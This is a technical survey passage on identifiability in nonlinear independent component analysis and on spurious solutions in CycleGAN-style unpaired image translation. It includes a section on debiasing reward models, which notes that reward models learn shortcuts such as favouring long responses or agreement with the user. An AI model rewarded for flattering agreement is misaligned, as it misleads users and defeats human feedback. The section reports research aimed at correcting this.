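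### Restricted mixing functions

The other approach restricts the mixing function and needs no auxiliary variable. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) defines identifiability for a class of functions together with a class of source distributions. The theorem for linear ICA is one example of an identifiability result in this sense.

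Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume does not make the sources recoverable, though the restriction can seem strong. If two sources are uniform on a square, we can stir the points inside a circle, as in the example of the essays with two marks, before mixing them. Stirring preserves area, so the combined function still satisfies the restriction.

Restricting the mixing to conformal maps, which preserve angles, is enough to make the sources recoverable. Near each point, such a map can only rotate, reflect and scale equally in all directions. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen with proving that two sources are recoverable up to a rotation if the mixing is conformal, and Buchholz and colleagues later extended the theory. However, in more than two dimensions the only conformal maps are Möbius transformations, which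 combine shifts, rotations, reflections, scalings and inversions in spheres. Zheng and Zhang consider this class of maps too restrictive for most real data.

### Independent mechanism analysis

In 2021, Gresele and colleagues proposed a looser restriction called independent mechanism analysis. It assumes that each source's influence on the observations is not fine-tuned to the influence of the others. Mathematically, small changes in different sources should move the observation in perpendicular directions, but the sizes of these movements can differ, unlike in a conformal map.

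The measure compares how far each source moves the observation with the volume these movements span. For two sources, we draw an arrow for each source's effect on the observation, multiply the arrows' lengths, and divide by the area of the parallelogram they form. This ratio is 1 if the arrows are perpendicular and larger otherwise. The measure is the average of the ratio's logarithm, so its lowest possible value is zero.

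This measure detects the Darmois construction in the earlier example, where x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂. The true sources have arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so the logarithm is zero everywhere. The construction replaced the sources with u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and u₂ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂). At s₁ = 0.2 and s₂ = 0.6, the arrows for u₁ and u₂ are (1.25, −0.625) and (0, 1.6). The product of their lengths is about 2.24 and the area is 2, so the ratio is about 1.12 and its logarithm is about 0.11.

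*Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes that the measure also detects other common classes of spurious solutions, and that reordering the sources or transforming each one separately doesn't change it. This doesn't show that the measure excludes all spurious solutions, though. The approach also depends on the true influences being perpendicular. If the instruments had recorded s₁ + s₂ and s₂, the arrows would have been (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the measure would have been above zero even for the true sources.

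### Structural sparsity

Zheng and colleagues restrict which sources affect which observations, not the form of the function. The *Jacobian* of the mixing function is the table of derivatives of each observation with respect to each source, and its *support* is the set of entries that are not zero everywhere. Their structural sparsity condition requires that for every source there is some group of observations that have only that source in common. The following pattern, in which × marks a dependence, meets it:

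| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | × | × | |
| x₂ | | × | × |
| x₃ | × | | × |

The observations x₁ and x₃ share only the source s₁, x₁ and x₂ share only s₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only s₃. With two sources and two observations, the condition would require each observation to depend on a single source, which means no mixing.

Among the models that fit the data, the method chooses one with the fewest dependences. The true pattern above has six. Suppose a model keeps s₃ but replaces s₁ and s₂ with two new sources that each depend on both. Then x₂, which depended on s₂ and s₃, generally depends on all three of the model's sources, and so does x₃. Even if x₁ depends on only one of them, the total is seven.

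The count doesn't exclude every spurious solution. In the Darmois construction, x₁ depends on the first new source, x₂ on the first two and x₃ on all three, which also makes six dependences. The theorem excludes this solution only through a further condition, which roughly requires that the effects of a new source not cancel out. The Darmois construction violates this condition because changing the third new source changes both s₁ and s₂, but their effects on x₁ cancel. This happens at every point, although Zheng and Zhang describe cancellation as rare. The condition is therefore a substantial assumption about the learned function, in addition to the assumption that the true function is sparse.

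The theorem's conditions make the sources recoverable up to their order and an invertible function of each. Sparsity can even separate Gaussian sources in a linear mixture, because rotating a sparse mixing matrix generally fills in its zeros. Volume preservation does not help identify the sources by itself, but Zheng and colleagues show that it does once each source has been recovered up to its own function. If the sources are also Gaussian, those functions must be linear.

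Whether real mixtures are sparse enough depends on the application. Zheng and Zhang argue that the condition is easier to meet when there are many more observations than sources, as in an image with millions of pixels and a few dozen factors. The condition can fail in a crowded room if some voices reach every microphone. Zheng and Zhang show that when some sources violate it, the others can still be recovered individually if an auxiliary variable shifts the distributions of the violating sources in enough ways.

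### Weak and strong identifiability

Almost all of these theorems leave the order of the sources undetermined, and most recover each source only up to an unknown function. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call such results *weak identifiability*. They describe two ways to get strong identifiability, which determines the sources completely, while still allowing flexible mixing functions.

The simplest way to remove the remaining indeterminacy is to fix the source distributions instead of learning them. Any change to the sources that still fits the data must then preserve each of these distributions. Suppose a model has a single source, s, whose distribution is fixed as uniform on [0,1] in one environment. The only smooth changes of scale that preserve this distribution are s and 1 − s. If the model also fixes a distribution that favours high values in a second environment, 1 − s is ruled out because it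 would favour low values. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that an iVAE becomes strongly identifiable in this way, given suitably different environments. Engineers can fix the distributions at the start or after some initial training. In the second case, later runs will agree on the order and scale of the sources, but these will be an arbitrary result of the initial training.

The other way is to use a triangular mixing function, in which x₁ is an increasing function of s₁ alone, x₂ depends on s₁ and increases with s₂, and so on. For a fixed source distribution, only one such function produces the observed data, so even a single environment is enough. But finding it amounts to the Darmois construction. If the data were the sum and difference of two sources and the model assumed uniform sources, it would return the same u₁ and u₂ as before, not the true sources. Strong identifiability guarantees that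 everyone who uses the model gets the same answer, but that answer is correct only if the true process fits the model.

### Can anyone check the conditions?

Most of the conditions concern the unobserved sources or the function that mixes them. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that recovering "true" factors requires believing that such factors exist and that the model contains the process that generated the data.

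Data can still count against some of the assumptions. With a single distribution, data can't count against independence, because the Darmois construction can always produce independent components. With an auxiliary variable u, the same unmixing function must produce independent components for every value of u. If no function does, the assumptions are wrong. Finding one is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the shifts were varied enough to exclude other solutions.

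Researchers therefore test the theorems mainly on artificial data with known sources. Zimmermann and colleagues generated ten factors and mixed them with a random neural network. They tested twelve settings, some of which deliberately violated their assumptions about the source distribution or the kind of clustering. In every setting, a linear function of the learned codes explained at least 98% of the variance in the true factors.

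Recovering each factor separately was less reliable. The average correlation between matched factors and codes stayed above 98% if either the assumed space or the assumed clustering was right. It fell to between 44% and 60% when both were wrong, or when the clustering was the same in every direction and the codes had no boundary. The linear measure was above 99% in those settings because rotations don't affect it. A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a stricter kind of recovery.

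In a separate test, even the linear measure dropped sharply once the factors were so uneven that they were more concentrated overall than the positive pairs, because the pairs were then no more alike than unrelated examples.

### How much data is enough?

The theorems assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a bound for the auxiliary-variable method. Let ε be 1 minus the average correlation between the true and recovered sources. According to the paper, the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ is proportional to

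(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of sources and Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source distributions for any two values of u. Halving the error would take four times as much data.

The condition behind this bound is too weak. It requires only that Δ be above zero, so that every value of u gives a different distribution. Gaussian sources with shifting means meet this condition, but Khemakhem and colleagues proved that they can still be indistinguishable from rotated versions of themselves. In that case, no amount of data would guarantee a small error.

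Jiang's experiments don't support the predicted rate either. Going from 500 to 10,000 samples should have cut the error by 78%, but in the best training setup the fitted trend corresponds to a cut of about 0.4%. Jiang attributes this to training that fails to find the minimum of the loss, and notes that the error did fall when training started close to the true solution, but the drop was only from 0.576 to 0.513.

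The results also conflict. The paper reports that 5,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.10 in one experiment with ten sources and Δ = 1. In another experiment with the same sample size, number of sources and Δ, it reports errors between 0.53 and 0.65. The paper's practical rule of about 500d/Δ samples for an error of 0.10 is therefore unreliable.

### Removing biases from reward models

Some applications don't need every source recovered separately. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. It can learn shortcuts, such as giving higher scores to long responses or ones that agree with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate out the factors behind these shortcuts and train the reward model only on the rest.

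The theorem assumes that hidden factors generate each prompt and response, and that an observed variable S, such as response length, indicates the bias. Some factors depend on S, and the goal is to recover the rest as a block, up to an invertible function of the whole block. This requires only two values of S, while an earlier approach that first recovered each biased factor individually needed 2n + 1 values for n such factors.

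The theorem requires a very strong condition. For every event that depends on the biased factors, there must be two values of S that give the event different probabilities. Suppose there is one biased factor, a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0 or 1 depending on S. The probability that it lies between 0 and 1 is 0.34 in both cases, so even this simple example violates the condition. The theorem also assumes that the function from factors to text is invertible. Text is discrete, so this cannot be literally true if the factors are continuous.

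The method might still work without its guarantee. It uses a VAE with a penalty for dependence between S and the factors that should be free of bias. On artificial data, the recovered and true factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

For a test on text, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to responses in a set of questions and answers, so that in training it usually went with the correct answer. They then varied how often it did so in the test data. In a second test, they selected shoe reviews so that positive ones mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and again varied the link. The table gives each method's accuracy on the test mixture where it did worst:

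| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the recovered factors | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Standard with a penalty for relying on the bias | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The new method did best in both tests, but a comparison on the shoe reviews suggests that most of the gain in accuracy did not come from separating the factors. A reward model trained on all the VAE's factors, including the biased ones, had a worst-case accuracy of 0.55, and leaving out the biased factors raised this only to 0.60. The separation had a clearer effect on a direct measure of reliance on colour and size, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

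Ng and colleagues also prove a result for biases that nobody has identified in advance. Their method uses several human raters, assumes that each has different biases, and recovers the factors that influence all of them. They did not test this version on text. If every rater prefers agreement, the method will treat agreement as part of what people want.

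## Which mappings does unpaired translation leave equally good?

Unlike in independent component analysis, where nobody observes the sources, people doing unpaired translation have many examples from both sides but don't know which belong together. For example, an engineer might want a program that turns a photo of a horse into a photo of a zebra in the same pose and the same field, but there are no matched pairs of such photos to learn from. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, used 939 photos of horses and 1,177 unrelated photos of zebras. Theorists have studied their method, CycleGAN, more closely than any other method for unpaired translation.

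Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that when a model's source distribution is fixed, its only indeterminacies are measure-preserving automorphisms (MPAs), the invertible maps that leave a distribution unchanged. Unpaired translation uses data from both domains, which fixes the source distribution and removes all ambiguity except the MPAs.

### The CycleGAN loss

Let P be the distribution of horse photos and Q the distribution of zebra photos. CycleGAN trains two *generators*, G from horses to zebras and F from zebras to horses. It also trains a *discriminator* for each collection of photos, a network that estimates the probability that an image came from that collection rather than from a generator.

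The adversarial term for G is

E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))],

where x is a horse photo, y is a zebra photo and D is the zebra discriminator. Training adjusts D to raise this quantity and G to lower it. With unlimited data and an unrestricted discriminator, G does best when G#P = Q, meaning that its outputs have exactly the distribution of zebra photos. D can then do no better than answer ½ every time. A second adversarial term does the same for F, with the aim that F#Q = P.

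Both adversarial terms score outputs as a group. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network could therefore map the horse photos to the zebra photos in any order and still match the distribution of zebra photos. They also found the adversarial terms hard to optimise alone, because training often ended with every input producing the same output.

They therefore added a *cycle-consistency* term, which compares each image with the result of translating it to the other domain and back:

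E‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖.

The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between pixels. The full loss is the two adversarial terms plus λ times this one, and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10.

Cycle consistency rules out mappings that have no inverse. In the example of the two examiners, 10x and 10 − 10x both turn uniform marks on [0,1] into uniform marks on [0,10], and so does the continuous function 10|2x − 1|. But this third function gives essays marked 0.2 and 0.8 the same mark, 6, so no function F can recover both original marks. The cycle term therefore excludes it and leaves 10x and 10 − 10x, which each have an inverse.

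There is also an optional *identity term*. When Zhu and colleagues translated Monet's paintings into photographs, the generator often turned daytime scenes into sunsets, which the other terms allowed. They added the penalty

E‖G(y) − y‖ + E‖F(x) − x‖,

which trains each generator to leave an image alone if it already belongs to the target collection. This helped to preserve the colours of the paintings.

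### Composing a solution with an MPA

For their theoretical analysis, Moriakov and colleagues replace each adversarial term with a divergence, which is zero exactly when two distributions are equal. Leaving aside the identity term, a perfect solution then has zero loss and satisfies G#P = Q and F#Q = P, with G and F undoing each other.

Now let m be any MPA of the horse photos, and define a new pair of generators,

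G′(x) = G(m(x)) and F′(y) = m⁻¹(F(y)).

Every term of the loss is still zero. As with the examiners' marks, the new pair matches both distributions, because neither m nor m⁻¹ changes P. Both round trips also return the original:

- F′(G′(x)) = m⁻¹(F(G(m(x)))) = m⁻¹(m(x)) = x.
- G′(F′(y)) = G(m(m⁻¹(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y.

Cycle consistency does not help because F′ undoes whatever m did. If the mirror image of any horse photo is as likely as the photo itself, then flipping is an MPA. A horse that faces left becomes a zebra that faces right, and the return translation flips it back. The round trip recovers the original photo exactly, even though every zebra faces the wrong way.

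CycleGAN's cycle term allows a generator to move objects, as long as their original positions can be recovered from the translated image. For example, a generator could move every nanoparticle in an electron microscope image to its mirror position, provided that the mirrored images are equally common. Users sometimes expect the term to keep objects in place. *A Lightweight Data-Augmented Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Instance Segmentation*, a study of electron microscope images, credits it with preserving details such as the shapes and positions of nanoparticles.

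Zhu and colleagues observed a similar swap when they trained CycleGAN to turn street photos into label maps, in which each colour stands for a kind of object. The model sometimes exchanged the labels for trees and buildings. A return generator that made the same exchange would reconstruct the photo perfectly. Zhu and colleagues suggested that resolving such ambiguities might require some weak form of labelling.

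More data would not identify the intended mapping either. Sun, Shen and Feng (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into CycleGAN*, prove an upper bound on how far a trained CycleGAN's loss is above the minimum, and the bound shrinks to zero as the samples and networks grow. They show that the minimum is zero by using the optimal transport maps between the two distributions, which move probability over the least total squared distance. These maps achieve zero loss, but they need not be the intended ones. In the examiner example, optimal transport gives 10x even if the second examiner was counting faults.

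### Every perfect solution differs by one MPA

Moriakov and colleagues also prove the converse. If (G, F) and (G′, F′) are any two perfect solutions, then translating a horse with the second and back with the first, m(x) = F(G′(x)), is an MPA. Applying G to it gives

G(m(x)) = G(F(G′(x))) = G′(x),

so the second solution is the first one composed with m. No other MPA would do, since applying F to both sides of G(m(x)) = G′(x) gives m(x) = F(G′(x)) again.

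Once we have one perfect solution, each MPA gives exactly one perfect solution, and there are no others. Mathematicians call a set with this structure a principal homogeneous space. Positions on a circle are an example, since any position can be reached from any other by exactly one rotation, but no position is marked as the starting point. Similarly, the loss doesn't single out one perfect solution as the correct one.

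Changing the target collection doesn't reduce the number of perfect solutions, as long as one still exists. If horses have a thousand MPAs, there are a thousand perfect ways to translate them into zebras, and a thousand for any other target that allows a perfect translation.

The argument holds only if at least one perfect solution exists, which requires the two collections to correspond one to one. Shrestha and Fu call this condition somewhat stringent. Without that correspondence, a network can still reduce the cycle loss by hiding information about the original image in the translated one.

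### Why almost every distribution has MPAs

Some distributions have no MPA except the identity. Suppose one collection consists of letters from English text and the other of symbols from similar text encrypted with a simple substitution cipher. If every letter has a different frequency, an invertible map that preserves the frequencies must send each letter to itself, so frequencies alone would be enough to break the cipher. If two letters were equally common, swapping them would be an MPA.

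Moriakov and colleagues show that, for the probability spaces that normally arise in practice, a distribution has a nontrivial MPA if it has two equally likely discrete values or any continuous part. A continuous part can be rearranged into an interval with uniform density, where we can swap two pieces of equal length. They argue that real images have a continuous part because sizes and lighting vary continuously. However, such a swap can be highly discontinuous, and a neural network probably would not learn it.

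Shrestha and Fu's proof gives continuous MPAs. It has three steps:

1. Use the Darmois construction to make the data uniform on a cube.
2. Reflect the cube through its centre, replacing each coordinate u with 1 − u.
3. Undo the construction.

The data's distribution does not have to be symmetric. For example, if waiting times at a bus stop have density e⁻ˣ, with x in minutes, short waits are common and long ones are rare. About 9.5% of waits are shorter than 0.1 minutes, and about 9.5% are longer than 2.35 minutes, so the reflection swaps 0.1 and 2.35. Applying it to every wait leaves the distribution unchanged.

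With two or more variables, we can use the same idea inside a small box. We make the data in the box uniform, stir the points inside a circle as in the example of the essays with two marks, and then undo the first step. Points outside the box stay where they are. If the density is continuous and positive, we can choose infinitely many such boxes, so there are infinitely many continuous MPAs. Some of them would change the translation of only a few unusual images.

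Smooth maps matter more in practice because neural networks represent them easily. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* notes that distributions with smooth densities have smooth measure-preserving automorphisms (MPAs). In two dimensions, we can picture the density as a hill and let every point move along its own contour line, faster where the hill is steeper. Contours are closer together on steep ground, and the extra speed exactly makes up for the narrower gap, so the density stays the same everywhere.

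Moriakov and colleagues give another construction for data from an invertible generator. Suppose that each image is x = f(z), where z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers and f is smooth with a smooth inverse on the set of images. Any rotation T leaves the distribution of z unchanged, so the map

m(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

leaves the distribution of images unchanged. It finds the Gaussian code behind an image, rotates it and generates a new image. Every rotation gives an MPA, and all of them are smooth on the set of images.

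Moriakov and colleagues cite Glow as an existing invertible generator of this kind, and consider its samples realistic enough to make the assumption plausible for natural images. But realistic samples show only that Glow's distribution is close to the real one. The maps preserve Glow's distribution exactly but the distribution of real photos only approximately, so they would raise the loss slightly.

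### Translating digits into digits

These results show that spurious solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Moriakov and colleagues gave CycleGAN a task with an obvious correct answer, which was to leave every image unchanged. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, as both the source and the target. In each training step, they drew two random batches from it and treated them as samples from different domains. They used a separate classifier to check whether each output showed the same digit as its input.

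The networks learned something close to a permutation of the digits rather than the identity. They turned most images of a given digit into images of one other digit, and they swapped some pairs, such as 2 and 6.

As a possible explanation, Moriakov and colleagues suggest that a network can change the digit in an image and keep its style, such as slant and thickness, if it can represent the two separately. If all ten digits are equally common and have the same range of styles, each of their 10! = 3,628,800 permutations gives an MPA. In MNIST the frequencies are only roughly equal, so most permutations are approximate solutions.

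Shrestha and Fu saw similar errors on a task where the correct mapping rotates each digit by 90 degrees. CycleGAN and other distribution-matching methods sometimes turned a digit into a different digit on its side. In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues ran six such methods on this task and found average pixel errors from 0.60 to 0.81. Their own method, which used one anchor pair and a further assumption about the mapping, had an error of 0.20.

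*Flow matching*, which does not use adversarial training, has the same problem. A network learns a velocity at each point, so that following the velocities carries the source distribution to the target distribution. The usual training procedure pairs source and target samples at random, so it has no information about which ones belong together. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, show examples in which both CycleGAN and flow matching turned photos of faces into cartoons of unrelated people.

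### Flipping brain scans

Moriakov and colleagues also tested translation between two kinds of MRI brain scan, T1 and FLAIR, which show the same tissue with different contrast. They suspected that a left-right flip would be nearly an MPA, because brains are roughly symmetrical. After training, they flipped the network's outputs and measured how much the loss changed. They also compared the outputs with the correct scans using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image fidelity in decibels. A fall of 10 decibels means a tenfold increase in squared error.

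They trained four models with different weights on an identity term:

| Measure | No identity term | Weight 10 | Weight 20 | Weight 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 3.36 |
| Loss, flipped | 1.01 | 2.31 | 4.62 | 11.27 |
| PSNR, T1 to FLAIR | 23.8 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| PSNR, T1 to FLAIR, flipped | 15.4 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| PSNR, FLAIR to T1 | 26.2 | 27.1 | 26.7 | 27.0 |
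| PSNR, FLAIR to T1, flipped | 15.6 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 16.0 |

Without the identity term, flipping raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01. The fidelity of T1-to-FLAIR translation fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, about a sevenfold increase in squared error. In a flipped scan, a tumour on the left side of the brain would appear on the right, so a small difference in loss can accompany a serious clinical error.

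This experiment is weaker evidence about training than the digit experiment. The networks had not learned to flip the scans, since their unflipped outputs were much closer to the correct ones. The table shows that the loss would have done little to prevent flipping.

### What the identity term fixed

With the identity term, flipping raised the loss much more. The increase was roughly proportional to the term's weight, at 1.85 for a weight of 10, 3.69 for 20 and 7.91 for 40. The flipped loss was about five times the unflipped loss at weights of 10 and 20, but only 3.4 times at 40.

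The higher weights barely improved the translations. From T1 to FLAIR, fidelity was 24.6 decibels at weights of both 10 and 40, compared with 23.8 without the term. Only one model was trained at each weight, so the difference of 0.8 could be chance. The term penalized one particular wrong solution more heavily, but the networks had not been learning that solution anyway.

Moriakov and colleagues also derive a limit on what the term can exclude. Their version penalises the change to each source image, E‖G(x) − x‖ + E‖F(y) − y‖, so it differs from the one that Zhu and colleagues used. Let α be its weight and L the full loss including it. For a smooth MPA m,

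L(G′, F′) ≤ max(C, 1) · L(G, F) + 2α · E‖m(x) − x‖,

where C is the most that m⁻¹ can stretch a distance. C is 1 for a flip, which stretches nothing. If an MPA stretches little and moves images only a short distance, the altered solution therefore has nearly the same loss as the original. A higher α loosens the bound, but it also penalises the correct translation if that has to change the image a lot. For very different kinds of scan, engineers would have to keep α small. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN for such translations in critical applications like medical imaging.

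A preference for small changes can even select the wrong solution. Suppose both examiners use a scale from 0 to 1 and the second counts faults, so the correct conversion is 1 − x. Every other term is zero for both this conversion and the wrong one, x, but the identity term averages 1 for the correct conversion and is 0 for the wrong one.

Zhu and colleagues' version of the term has a different weakness. It trains G to leave zebra photos unchanged, but the task is to translate horse photos. If no image belongs to both collections, any mapping from horses to zebras is compatible with leaving zebras unchanged, so the term excludes none of the spurious solutions. It can help only through how the network generalises from one kind of image to the other, as it apparently did with Monet's colours.

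In practice its effects have been mixed. In 2024 Shrestha and Fu compared CycleGAN with and without the term, measuring the perceived distance between each output and the correct image. Adding the term reduced this distance from 0.34 to 0.27 on the rotated digits, but increased it from 0.43 to 0.65 on the task of turning outlines of shoes into rotated pictures of shoes. It also made the outputs less realistic in both tasks, according to a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images. *Unsupervised content-preserving transformation for optical microscopy* reports dropping the term because it did not help preserve the content of the images.

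### Why are failures not more common?

CycleGAN often produces good translations, which is puzzling because the loss allows so many wrong ones. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture has a major influence, since their theorem implies that the loss cannot be what keeps failures from being more common.

Their own experiments fit this suspicion. The generator that permuted digits compressed each image through a narrow layer and then rebuilt it. The generators for brain scans had skip connections, which pass fine detail directly from early layers to late ones and make it easy to keep everything in place. But the two experiments also used different images and tasks, so we can't tell from them how much the architecture mattered.

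Zhu and colleagues found a similar tendency in their own generators, which were good at changing colour and texture but had little success with shape. When they tried to turn dogs into cats, the network barely changed the dogs. They thought the architecture might be responsible. A generator that rarely changes shapes will rarely mirror a horse, but it will also fail when the correct translation requires a new shape. Another proposal is that training favours simple mappings and the intended mapping is often among the simplest.

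## What if the intended mapping is not an optimum?

In the examples of unpaired translation so far, the intended mapping had the lowest possible loss, but so did other mappings. A suitable architecture can still lead training to the intended one in that case. But if another function has a lower loss than the intended mapping, training pushes the model away from the intended mapping, and a larger network or a better optimiser makes the model more likely to learn the wrong function.

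CycleGAN has this problem when the true relation loses information. Many aerial photographs correspond to the same street map, because maps leave out roof colours and trees. The cycle-consistency term still penalises every difference between a photograph and its reconstruction from the map.

### Storing a mark in the small digits

Suppose the first examiner gives each essay two marks, for argument and for style, while the second marks only the argument. All marks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the marks for argument and style are independent. The intended conversion G keeps the argument mark and drops the style mark. Its outputs have the right distribution, but no return function F can recover the style mark from them. F's best guess is 0.5 for every essay, which is off by 0.25 on average.

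Another conversion has a lower loss. It writes the first two digits of the argument mark, then takes digits alternately from the style mark and the rest of the argument mark. Marks of 0.6342 for argument and 0.81 for style become 0.638412. The digits of an evenly spread number are independent and equally likely, so the outputs are still evenly spread, and even a perfect discriminator could not tell them from real marks. F can recover both marks exactly by putting the digits back in order. Every term of the loss is therefore at its minimum. The result differs from the intended one by less than 0.01, so someone who checked it to two digits would think it was correct.

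### The signal in the maps

No network could learn this digit-shuffling function exactly, but Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN learns something similar. Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then used it to translate new photographs into maps and back. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was solid grey there, yet the reconstructed photograph had every dot in place. They saw the same thing with nearly every photograph, and with other data sets.

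When they amplified the local contrast of the generated maps, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty. To test whether the reconstruction depended on this pattern, they added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine pattern.

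They also made two separate edits to one photograph, each adding a tree at a different place on a grass field, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a reconstruction with both trees. Each change extended far beyond the tree's location. Adding one of these changes to the map of a different photograph did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended on the rest of the image.

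Chu and colleagues connect this to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network produce a very different output. They chose a target photograph x\* and an unrelated map, and adjusted the map y step by step to reduce

‖F(y) − x\*‖,

where F is the generator that turns maps into photographs. A faint change to virtually any map was enough to make F produce the target. This is stronger evidence than the noise test that the visible streets had little influence on the reconstruction.

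The cycle term, ‖F(G(x)) − x‖, has the same form, except that training adjusts the generator G instead of a single map. In effect, this trains G to produce adversarial examples for F. Engineers usually train a network to resist such examples, but here training also adjusts F to reduce the cycle term, which makes F more sensitive to them. The change needed to produce a chosen photograph became smaller as training went on.

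A hidden signal can also make a bad translation look successful to anyone who checks only the reconstruction. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) shows a street scene in which CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. In *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), CycleGAN turned masks showing the positions of cell nuclei into microscope images. In one case the image showed only one nucleus, but the return generator recovered almost the whole mask.

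### When the proportions differ

Even without the cycle term, distribution matching can exclude the intended mapping. Suppose 50% of the brain scans in the source collection show a tumour, but only 20% in the target collection do. A correct translation would leave 50% with tumours, so the translated scans could not match the target distribution.

Let p be the share of source scans with tumours and q the share in the target. If a translation removes a fraction a of the tumours and adds tumours to a fraction b of the healthy scans, an exact match requires

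p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = q.

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, this gives a = 0.6 + b, so at least 60% of the tumours must disappear, or 30 in every 100 scans. The match also allows worse translations, such as one that removes every tumour and adds one to 40% of the healthy scans. If both shares are 50%, the equation becomes a = b, which allows the correct translation but also one that swaps sick and healthy patients.

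Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this on synthetic brain scans, translating between FLAIR and T1 as in the flipping experiment. They trained a CycleGAN model on each of eleven target collections, in which the share of scans with tumours ranged from 0% to 100%. Half the source scans had tumours in every case. They then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in translations of 300 new scans. The more tumours the target collection contained, the more the classifier detected in the translations. The model trained only on healthy targets removed tumours, and the one trained only on targets with tumours added them to healthy brains.

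The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so its counts are rough, but the changes are also visible in the images. Cohen and colleagues trained two other kinds of model for comparison. One that only minimised pixel error changed the diagnosis least, though it failed on tumours if it had seen none in training. It also had the advantage of learning from matched pairs of scans, which CycleGAN did not have. The researchers advise doctors not to interpret translated scans directly, but do not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

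Face collections can differ in the same way. *Light Unbalanced Optimal Transport* reports that a standard set of face photographs has about 7,000 adult men, 3,500 adult women, 15,000 young men and 23,000 young women. Men make up 67% of the adults but 39% of the young people. A translation from adult to young faces that matched the target exactly would have to turn at least 41% of the men into women.

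### Blocking the hidden signal

Since faint noise destroys the signal, one remedy is to disturb each translated image before the return generator receives it. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) put a denoising network between the two generators. They used this method to turn daytime driving scenes into night scenes. A network trained on these scenes to label objects did better than one trained on ordinary CycleGAN images.

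Bashkirova and colleagues added random noise instead. They measured the hidden signal by replacing each colour in a generated map with the nearest colour used in real maps, which erases faint patterns, and recording how much the reconstruction error rose. On aerial photographs, training with noise reduced this increase from 21.8 to 12.3. Most of the translation errors remained, however, with map accuracy improving only from 23.3% to 24.2%, compared with 30.1% for a model trained on matched pairs.

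Utz and colleagues compared three treatments, including their own, a filter that removes the finest half of the image's frequencies. They trained a nucleus detector on the generated images and tested it on real ones. The table gives its F1 score, which combines missed nuclei and false detections, for a loose and a strict standard of overlap with the true outlines:

| Treatment during training | Loose standard | Strict standard |
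|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Filter | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Random noise | 50.3 | 44.5 |

These are averages over three runs. The noise results varied widely, probably because noise made training unstable. The denoising network left some of the signal. With the filter, the reconstructed masks matched the generated images closely, but the images still differed from the original masks. Utz and colleagues therefore used the reconstructed masks as labels for the detector. This works for making training data, where any correctly labelled image is useful, but it would not help someone who needs a faithful translation of a particular image.

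The essay example suggests why blocking the signal may not be enough. Noise of about 0.01 makes every digit after the second unreadable. But another conversion could keep only the first digit of the argument mark and write the style mark after it, so that 0.6342 and 0.81 become 0.681. The errors in the two reconstructed marks add up to about 0.17 on average, compared with 0.26 for the intended conversion. The wrong conversion still has the lower loss, but it is now easier to notice because it can change the argument mark by almost 0.1.

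### Giving the lost information somewhere to go

Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels to hold the information that a map leaves out. In the essay example, G would return the argument mark and, separately, the style mark. The intended conversion would then be an optimum, with zero loss, but it would tie with many others, including one that swapped the two marks.

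Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, developed a related idea for target collections that contain something the source lacks, such as tumours when every source scan is healthy. Training works as follows:

1. When the model translates a target scan into the source domain, a small network scores each internal feature for whether it has a counterpart there. The model sets aside those that do not, such as the tumour's, and generates the scan from the rest.
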